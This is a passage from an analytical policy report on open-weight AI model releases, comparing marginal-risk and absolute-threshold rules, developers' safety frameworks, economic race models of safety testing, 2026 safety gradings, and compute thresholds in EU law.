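The marginal-risk rule is easier to apply than an absolute threshold, because a developer can run the same test on its own model and its rivals' models. With an absolute threshold, the developer has to decide how much ability is too much and then show that its model has less, which can be difficult. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can mislead, because developers rarely agree on a baseline.

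### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines used the comparison

OpenAI applied both rules to gpt-oss, checking it against the High threshold and against existing open models. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI couldn't intervene after releasing gpt-oss. They found "minimal marginal risk".

OpenAI had judged gpt-oss to be below High, its absolute threshold, so it didn't need the comparison with existing open models to justify the release. The release is therefore a precedent for using marginal risk as an extra check, but not for publishing a model that has reached High because a rival has already published one.

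Thinking Machines relied more on comparison with other models. Inkling and Inkling-Small were not the most capable models available, so the company "primarily" considered whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. It also tested them with harmful requests, some involving tools, and with prompts in 17 languages that used text, images and sound. It reports that the results in each area were similar to those of other open models.

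Thinking Machines called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it could make it easier to cause harm. These questions are worth asking because a test score can miss all three factors. But the company published no measure of them and no absolute threshold, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

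### How permitted releases add up

The main problem with the marginal-risk rule is that each release that adds risk raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose existing open models score 40 on a danger test, each new release may add up to 3 points, and a score above 50 would be unacceptable. Four releases in a row could each follow the rule and bring the score to 52.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Marginal-risk rule | Fixed limit of 50 |
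|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 43 | 46 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 46 | 49 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | Allowed | Barred |

After $n$ releases that each add the full $\delta$, the best open model scores

$$B_n=B_0+n\delta$$

The total risk passes the limit once $n$ is greater than $(L-B_0)/\delta$, which here is $10/3$, so the fourth release exceeds it. Yet no developer has broken the marginal-risk rule. If the four models come from four companies, each company has released one model and added only 3 points.

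A smaller $\delta$ would only delay the problem. At 1 point per release, the eleventh release passes the limit, and a dozen developers publishing models might get there quickly. Freezing the baseline works better. If every release in a given year were measured against the 40 points available in January, the second model in the table would count as an increase of 6 and fail. But unless somebody also limits the total over several years, the increases will still add up past the limit, only more slowly.

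Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because a developer may treat any difference within the margin of error as no difference. A developer that fine-tunes neither model, or only the rival's, could also miss a real increase in risk.

How much the total score matters depends on how harm rises with it. If every point adds the same small amount of risk, a fixed limit at 50 is arbitrary. But an attack often depends on one hard step, and the point at which a model becomes able to help with that step could add much more risk than the previous few points did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such abilities bottleneck capabilities and recommends paying particular attention to them. A fixed limit makes most sense just below such a bottleneck, if testers can find it.

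### When withholding a model changes little

A developer can reply that withholding a model is pointless if people can already download an equally capable one. An attacker who has that model gains no new ability from a second that does the same things. Withholding the second would not stop attackers, but it would deprive researchers, businesses and defenders of a useful tool.

Withholding a model could even make things slightly worse, because the models that remain available may have weaker safeguards than the withheld one. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for instance, rarely refused in the British government's hacking tests. Ordinary users would be better off with a more carefully trained model, even though a determined attacker can remove the refusals from either model.

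An absolute threshold is also harder to justify once an open model has crossed it. In the example, open models have now reached 52. A limit of 50 would stop only the companies that respect it from publishing a model that scores 51, even though anyone can already download a stronger one.

This reply is correct when the two models are equally useful to people who might misuse them. It doesn't justify the four releases in the table, because each of those models was better than anything available before. Two models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

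Whether a release adds risk can depend on the hardware people have, because the best open models are usually far too large for a home computer. Suppose the best open model of any size scores 48, the best one that fits on a gaming card scores 35, and a developer wants to publish a new model for gaming cards that scores 42. The new model easily passes a test of added risk if it is compared with all open models, because it is 6 points behind the best one, but it fails if it is compared only with models that run on the same hardware, because it is 7 points ahead.

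Meta's tests of Muse Glimmer show the same pattern on a small scale. The model was slightly worse than the much larger Kimi K3 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but better than both models of similar size. This shows that a small model can extend what people can do with models they run at home without extending what open models as a whole can do. It isn't evidence that Meta should have withheld Muse Glimmer, which trailed Gemma 4 on most of the other tests.

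Hardware requirements matter less for attackers with money. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Groups that can already do this gain little from a smaller model with the same score, while a skilled developer with one server could gain a lot.

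**Ease of use.** Testers often give a model good tools and many attempts, which hides how much work it takes to get a dangerous answer. A model that succeeds on the first try is more useful to a novice than one that needs a hundred tries, even if both eventually solve the same problems. Refusals make less difference, because novices can download a version that someone else has modified not to refuse.

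A developer's reputation can affect how much risk a release adds, even when equally capable open models already exist. A bank that won't use a model from an unfamiliar company may trust one from Google or OpenAI, so a famous developer's model can reach many new users. Few of them will be attackers, and attackers have little reason to care about the brand. Accidents are the larger concern, because a flaw in a popular model spreads to the products that other companies build on it. A popular model probably also attracts more of the tools and modified versions that make misuse easier.

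**What rivals would have done.** Developers sometimes argue that a rival would soon have released an equal model anyway. This is weaker than pointing to a model that people can already download, because it is a prediction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes an equal model in two months and a 20% chance that nobody does so within a year. During that year, withholding the model keeps its abilities out of open circulation for an average of

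$$0.8\times2+0.2\times12=4\text{ months}$$

More than half of the four-month delay comes from the 20% chance that the prediction of a rival release is wrong. The delay could give defenders time to fix flaws, so withholding a model can still be useful even when a rival release is fairly likely. Rivals also don't always publish as soon as they can. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

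The reply is therefore strong for a model that is no better and no easier to use than an existing open model of similar size. A developer should be able to show this by testing both models the same way. The reply is much weaker for the first small model to match a large one, or for a release justified only by what a rival is expected to do next.

### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. These frameworks mostly set fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's also lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, and an earlier version of Google's had a similar clause.

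The clause in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

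The conditions are better than none, particularly the public acknowledgement. The last condition is weak because it is easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. OpenAI itself also judges whether the overall risk has increased, which brings back the cumulative problem, because each adjustment may look harmless compared with what others have already done.

The clause would help OpenAI more with its closed models than with open ones. If a rival published a High model whose refusals anyone could remove, OpenAI could relax the monitoring of its own hosted model and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. But if OpenAI published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers could remove its refusals too. OpenAI would need a safeguard that survives retraining, such as effective filtering of the training data, to claim that its open model was better protected.

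OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary procedure. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any public notice that the standard had changed. There is no evidence that this has happened.

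The clause may have changed since 2025. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and Astra reached that level in September 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rules on accepting risk use fixed tiers and include no exception for what rivals do.

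Google used to have a broader exception than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The passage set no conditions, such as announcing a change or staying safer than the rival. In a post explaining the update, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions lose much of their value to society if the others don't take them.

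Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, removes those words from the same passage but keeps the observation that Google's measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes how well the measures work and doesn't by itself allow Google to drop them. The new wording is better, but Google may have as much discretion in practice as before, since the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

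Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, says the company compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies'. Meta has no explicit clause about lowering safeguards because a rival did, but it may reconsider its safeguards "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve", which could mean tightening or loosening them.

Meta made a more important change to its main standard. Under the 2025 version, a model reached the high or critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This was close to a marginal-risk rule, because a model could hardly "uniquely enable" an attack if an equally capable one was available. Meta now mainly considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack, which it defines as being a material factor. Two equally capable models can both be material factors, so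 Meta can no longer easily excuse a model's risk by pointing to a rival's release.

The same revision allows Meta to deploy a model rated high if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. Previously, Meta would not release such a model. Reducing the risk that far should still be hard for open-weight models, because Meta says it tests the safeguards against attackers who can train the model further. It also commits to worst-case fine-tuning before it publishes a model's weights. Meta says its standards apply to both open and closed frontier models.

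But the framework covers only models that count as frontier AI, and Meta decides this partly by comparison. A model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it took at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, or if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. This last criterion is a useful protection against gradual increases, but only after Meta has given an earlier model that rating.

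Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has less bearing on open releases. As long as Anthropic publishes no general-purpose open models, anything the policy allows in response to rivals can affect only hosted models.

### The November 2026 proposal

The clearest proposal for absolute limits on open models comes from people who want open releases to continue. Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026, sponsored by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The framework is voluntary, but Z.ai would have to delay its own products if it followed the rules.

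The framework uses red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and yellow lines to give early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. Tse and colleagues take both from a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026, and adapt them to models that the developer can no longer control after release.

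They then sort models into three zones. A developer may fully release a green-zone model if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or gradual release, for example through a hosted service or to approved researchers. The developer suspends or postpones the release of a red-zone model. If a model's weights are already public when it turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining option is to strengthen society's defences.

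The limits should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues give three reasons: people will use the model in settings the developer can't control, every type of attacker gets access at once, and a well-resourced group can get more capability from the weights than the developer's version shows. The framework gives no figure for the difference. If the limit in the earlier example were 50 for closed models and 45 for open ones, the first release, at 43, would go ahead, and the second, at 46, would not.

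Tse and colleagues would still use marginal risk, but mostly to decide how much testing a model needs. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests. They also want developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one, a step the marginal-risk rule lacks.

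These lines can move, because Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor, and one factor is how well a society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could be acceptable next year, after hospitals and power companies have improved their security. This flexibility is sensible, since the danger depends on the defences. But it also gives a developer in a hurry room to argue for release, and the framework provides no outside body to settle the argument.

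The framework also leaves a hard case partly unresolved. If a rival has already published a model that crosses a red line, the framework's reasoning about marginal risk implies that releasing an equivalent model adds minimal risk. Yet a developer is supposed to suspend release "whenever" a model crosses a red line, which suggests that the red line takes priority. A developer that suspended release would lose customers and might not reduce the danger at all, though it would at least help prevent one company's violation from becoming everyone's new standard.

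Z.ai released GLM-5.3 before publishing the framework, so its record doesn't yet show how strict the red lines are. A useful red line for cyberattacks would have to specify whether a developer may release a model that can build working attacks on Firefox, as GLM-5.3 can, and on what terms.

The proposal would change little for smaller models like Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, and recommends lighter measures for models well below that level. This saves effort, but the level keeps rising. The usual lag suggests that models that run on a single gaming card could match Astra's general abilities during 2027. They could still count as well below the frontier by then, even though OpenAI considered Astra dangerous enough to need its strictest safeguards.

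## Whether competition weakens safety work before a release

Safety tests take time, and a rival may release its model while a company is still testing its own. In economic models, competition weakens safety work only under certain conditions, and much depends on who pays for an accident. There is little evidence from real companies, and most of it concerns closed flagship models. No study appears to isolate the effect of open releases on safety work.

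### A race between two developers

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race between two developers over several rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost $c$, or skips them and works $s$ times as fast. The developers share a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speed. The table gives one developer's payoff per round, with numbers for $b=4$, $c=1$ and $s=1.5$.

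| | Rival is safe | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | $b/2-c=1$ | $b/(s+1)-c=0.6$ |
| Developer skips safety | $sb/(s+1)=2.4$ | $b/2=2$ |

Skipping safety always pays here, and both developers earn more if both skip it, because the table leaves out accidents. As a simplification of how the full model treats them, suppose each developer that skips safety also expects to lose $L$. Against a safe rival, it compares $2.4-L$ with 1. Against an unsafe rival, it compares $2-L$ with 0.6. Either way it skips safety if $L$ is below 1.4. But both developers do better safe once $L$ exceeds 1, since they then get 1 each instead of $2-L$. Between 1 and 1.4, each developer skips safety although both would gain if neither did. In general, this happens when

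$$c<L<c+\frac{b(s-1)}{2(s+1)}$$

The range disappears if skipping safety brings no gain in speed ($s=1$), and it widens as the market or the speed gain grows. Precautions that can run alongside other work without delaying the release should therefore suffer less from competition than tests that hold it up.

In the full model, the developer that finishes first also wins a prize much larger than $b$, and a developer that skipped safety may lose everything in an accident. With $s=1.5$, the formulas imply that private and common interest conflict when the accident risk is between 33% and 78%. Developers copy whichever strategy earns more, so skipping safety can spread even when an accident is more likely than not. Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help, although this strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games. An enormous prize for finishing first is a poor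 fit for free laptop models, because several of them can succeed at once, though it may fit a race to build superintelligence.

### When outsiders bear most of the loss

The example assumes that developers bear the losses from their own accidents. If an attacker uses an open model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the developer can't limit the damage by recalling the weights. Suppose the total expected loss is $D$ and the developer bears only part of it.

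| Developer's share of the loss | It skips safety if $D$ is below | Both developers prefer safety if $D$ is above | Safety is better overall if $D$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 14 | 10 | 1 |

The last column includes the developers' profits and everyone's losses, but not what customers gain from getting models sooner. Developers who bear 10% of the losses skip safety work when losses are between 1 and 14, compared with between 1 and 1.4 for developers who bear all of them.

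An agreement between the two developers would solve the problem in only a small part of this range. If $D$ is 12, both would gain from agreeing to do the safety work. If $D$ is 5, both prefer to skip it, and outsiders bear the harm. The developers would then gain nothing from a voluntary agreement, but a law that made them pay for more of the damage would change their decision.

Open releases can also change the size of the market. If free models cut $b$ from 4 to 2, the developer has less to gain from hurrying, and the loss at which it stops skipping safety falls from 1.4 to 1.2. But two safe developers would then earn nothing, since their income would only cover their precautions. So the model doesn't show clearly whether cheaper AI makes developers more careful. It also leaves out companies that release a small model to protect their flagship. Such a company may still be in a hurry, as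 Altman was in his 2022 email about releasing a model before Stability AI.

### When the leader's advantage shrinks

Open releases have a clearer role in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate and extend. Developers differ in capability, and precautions slow them down. Each developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, $q$, is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If all developers know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses

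$$q=\begin{cases}\Delta/e & \text{if }\Delta<e\\ 1 & \text{if }\Delta\ge e\end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up, and $e$ measures how much developers mind losing, from 0 if a rival's victory is as good as their own to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

With $e=0.5$, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If its advantage shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could then narrowly win by choosing a safety level of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Losing has the same expected payoff, because the leader has a 0.2 chance of avoiding disaster and that outcome is worth 0.5 to the runner-up. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

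A strong open model could reduce the leader's advantage by giving weaker developers something to build on and study. If this theoretical model is right, open releases at the level of DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3 put more pressure on the leaders' safety work than Gemma 4 12B does, since rivals can learn little from a small model about how to match a flagship. However, the theoretical model makes the extreme assumptions that there is a single winner and that a disaster ruins everybody equally. Misuse of an open model would more likely do limited damage, mostly to people outside the labs.

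Bova and colleagues use the model to support a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. Losing the race would then matter less, so the leader could be more careful. Such a promise would have little effect on small open models, which don't bring in enormous profits.

### An experiment with the same payoffs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race with the payoffs in the first table. They recruited participants online and told each to act as a company competing with one other company. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was in front at the end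 won 100 units, far more than the roughly 20 units that nine rounds of unsafe choices would bring.

Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. If a player chose unsafe development in every round, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

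They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to follow their rival's last choice. For a player who had just chosen safely and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

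The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm the patterns before anyone relies on them. This experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group playing alone. Choosing between two buttons is also very different from running a company that has lawyers, a reputation and staff who may object.

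If labs copy each other's lapses, one company's hasty open release could affect many others because the whole industry can see it. A careful release would be equally visible, and in the experiment, players were more likely to switch to safe development if their rival had just been safe.

### When one company adapts another's model

The race models treat a developer as if it alone determined how safe its product is. With an open model, another company often does the last part of the work, such as turning Gemma into a medical assistant. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that gives a model an amount of safety $x$ and an adapter that adds a further amount $y$. In the simplest version, the developer's profit $P_1$ and the adapter's profit $P_2$ are

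$$P_1=\delta r(x+y)-c_0x^2,\qquad P_2=(1-\delta)r(x+y)-c_1y^2$$

Revenue rises by $r$ for each unit of safety, and the developer receives a share $\delta$ of it. Costs rise with the square of the effort, scaled by $c_0$ and $c_1$, so each further improvement costs more than the last. In the table, $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are 1, and $\delta$ is 1/2, an equal split of the revenue.

| Legal minimum | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
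|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak safety minimum that applies only to the adapter makes the product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule. The developer knows the adapter must reach a safety level of 0.49 anyway, so it stops contributing to safety and leaves the adapter with almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, there is always some weak minimum that backfires as long as the two companies share the revenue. Strong minimums for both companies double safety and raise both profits, because neither company can leave the safety work to the other.

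The backfiring result doesn't carry over well to free models. A developer that gives its weights away usually gets no share of the adapter's revenue, so $\delta$ is 0. In this example, even without a rule, the developer would then contribute nothing to safety and the adapter would do all the work needed to reach 0.50. A weak rule for adapters therefore couldn't reduce the developer's contribution. Real developers of open models do contribute, probably because a dangerous model would damage their reputation or bring regulation. Those motives work like a share of the revenue, and a developer that could blame the adapter for any failure might then cut back as the theory predicts.

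A larger problem is that the adapter in this model can only add safety or leave it unchanged. Anyone who downloads open weights can also remove safeguards, and a criminal group won't follow a rule for adapters. The model is therefore much more useful for understanding companies that build lawful products than for understanding the misuse that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss examined.

### Competition among companies that use AI

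Competition can also encourage safety if customers suffer from unsafe products. In the October 2026 paper on market incentives, Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to a model and several firms that compete using it. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. Each firm has a target level of safety training, $k_m$, and tops up whatever the provider has already done:

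$$k^*=\max(0,\;k_m-n^\rho)$$

The provider invests $n$, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's training is for the firm's own work. The firms set a higher safety target than the one that would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it take business from the others. With four firms, moderately similar products ($\gamma=0.5$) and a typical learning curve ($\beta=1$), the target is 41% higher than the joint optimum.

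Adding competitors can still reduce how much each firm spends on safety. With the same values, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's target by about an eighth, because each firm sells less and so has less money at stake in every accident. Competing firms still spend more than a cartel of the same firms would.

A legal minimum for safety can lower safety in the model by Laufer and colleagues, but never does in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler way Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Whether weak rules backfire depends on details that are hard to observe in a real market, so neither result alone is a good basis for a law.

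An appendix to the paper considers open models directly. If firms could use an open model instead, they could bargain to pay the provider less, but the provider would invest just as much in safety because an extra unit of safety would still be worth the same to the firms. If they actually switched to the open model, total safety would generally be lower because they would lose the provider's contribution.

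In this theoretical model, an open release does not weaken a rival's safety work, which is the most direct theoretical answer to the question. But the model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also has no release date, so the provider can't save time by testing less. It describes a bank choosing an AI model for customer service fairly well, but is a poor description of a lab rushing to release a model before its rival.

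### OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1

The clearest sign that an open release changed a rival's plans came in January 2025. Soon after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called it an impressive model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. A few days later he said that OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). An earlier release doesn't have to mean less testing, since a company can also cut features or release a finished model it was holding back.

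Reports about testing followed in April. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days for o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers at the company thought it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

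These accounts support the claim that competition shortened the tests, but they differ on which competitors mattered. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI, of which only Meta was known mainly for open models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) instead points to open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek. It is a weaker source than the other two, and it also attributes its information to eight OpenAI employees and outside testers, so the emphasis on DeepSeek may be its own reading of the same investigation.

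The number of days is an imperfect measure of testing. GPT-4 was a new kind of product, and a company that has built automated tests can run them faster the next time. OpenAI also says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, including versions with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology tests. This access can make a short test more informative. But the people who complained in April 2025 that testing had become less thorough were doing the testing themselves, so their view is better evidence than the number of days.

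### The postponed open model

OpenAI's behaviour with gpt-oss that summer suggests the opposite. It had planned to release the model before the end of June 2025, but that month Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. This delay was meant to improve the model's quality, so it is not evidence of caution.

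OpenAI's second delay of its open-weight model was for safety. By 10 July, journalists expected the model the following week. Two days later, The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman wanted more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, gave a reason that applies to every open release: "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

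Chinese open models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were gaining ground around that time. A company that cared only about being ahead would have had good reason to release immediately, so the delay shows that competitive pressure doesn't always override other concerns.

OpenAI's three-week delay in releasing gpt-oss is limited evidence of how much safety mattered to the company. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so the delay cost it little revenue, and it may also have used the time to improve the model. OpenAI's published study doesn't show how much of its safety work on gpt-oss took place during the delay.

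The two episodes suggest that OpenAI was more careful with an open model than with some closed ones. In April, people complained about rushed tests of a flagship that the company could still correct after launch, while in July it held back a weaker model that it couldn't correct once released. That is a sensible way to divide limited testing time, but it means pressure from open rivals may weaken testing of closed flagships more than testing of the open models released in response.

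### Why the effect of open releases is hard to isolate

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change the outcome. It recommends establishing competition's effect separately for each setting.

Nobody seems to have measured whether open releases weaken rivals' safety testing. A researcher would need to compare how thoroughly several labs tested similar models shortly after a rival's strong open release and when there had been no such release. Labs rarely publish how long they tested or what they left out. Strong open models now appear so often that there are few periods without one to use for comparison, and rivals also release closed models in the same months. Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI hurried in early 2025 because of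 R1, Gemini or Grok.

A smaller study would still be useful. Labs could report when each model was ready for testing, when each major test took place and when they made the release decision. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's open release. The results would be weak evidence of cause, but better than the recollections of unnamed employees.

### Independent gradings in 2026

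The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades the safety practices of large developers. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. It scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

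The table sets three of the index's six areas beside what each company releases openly.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Open general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | Smaller models |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | Smaller models |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Smaller models and an old flagship |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D | Strongest models |
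| Alibaba | F | D- | D | Mostly smaller models |
| xAI | D- | D | D | An old flagship |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | Strongest models |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | Strongest models |

The three companies that publish their strongest models all have an F for risk assessment, but so does Alibaba, which keeps its flagship closed, and xAI does little better. The companies also differ in size, age and country, and the index partly measures how much they disclose, so the grades are weak evidence that open developers neglect safety. They describe whole companies, so they can't show how carefully Google tested Gemma 4.

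Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as an early erosion of the voluntary safety system. One of the graders, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

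This is better evidence of competitive pressure than a low grade, because some of the companies gave their rivals as a reason. Yet the same index ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, for its broad range of tests and work with outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall. Companies can thus expand their testing while weakening their commitments. A test may take a few weeks, but a company that pauses could lose its place in the market, so it makes sense that competition would affect pledges to pause first.

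Tests of the models themselves also show large differences between developers under similar competitive pressure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two closed models held up against its attacks, while those of two others failed at little cost. All four developers compete for the same customers, so rivalry alone can't explain the gap. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December on a ranking of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. That fits with open developers doing less safety work, but it doesn't show that competition is the reason.

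Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that companies are adopting more policies for responsible AI and that more safety benchmarks exist, but that this work isn't keeping pace with the use of AI. A company can do more testing every year and still be no safer if its models' usefulness to attackers grows faster than its testing.

### Releases that companies held back

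Some developers still delay releases despite competition. Thinking Machines delayed Inkling-Small and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, though both are small companies with strong rivals. But the record for open models is mixed, as Meta's handling of Llama 4 showed.

The US government prompted the best-known restrictions on model access in 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess it, and opened it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. These cases show that a leading lab can accept a delay despite competition, but they don't show that it would have chosen one without government involvement.

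A developer may also find a government request easier to accept than a voluntary delay if its rivals expect the same treatment. In the two-developer example, a rule that makes both companies take precautions removes the speed advantage of skipping them. The government can ask for restrictions on a closed model even after launch, as it did with Anthropic, but any such request for an open model has to come before the weights are published.

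## What laws and government reviews require of smaller open models

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced AI, but their strictest duties apply only to models trained with more computing than smaller models normally need. Lawmakers measure this computing in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But computing is only a rough guide to ability, and developers keep making more capable models with the same amount.

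### One small model against four thresholds

Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token of text. Take an invented model with $P=30$ billion parameters and $D=15$ trillion training tokens:

$$C\approx6PD=6\times(30\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=2.7\times10^{24}$$

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. The example's parameter count is about the same as Muse Glimmer's, but its token count is made up.

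| Rule | Threshold in operations | The example model | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | $10^{23}$ | 27 times the threshold | Yes |
| EU, models with systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | 27% of the threshold | Yes |
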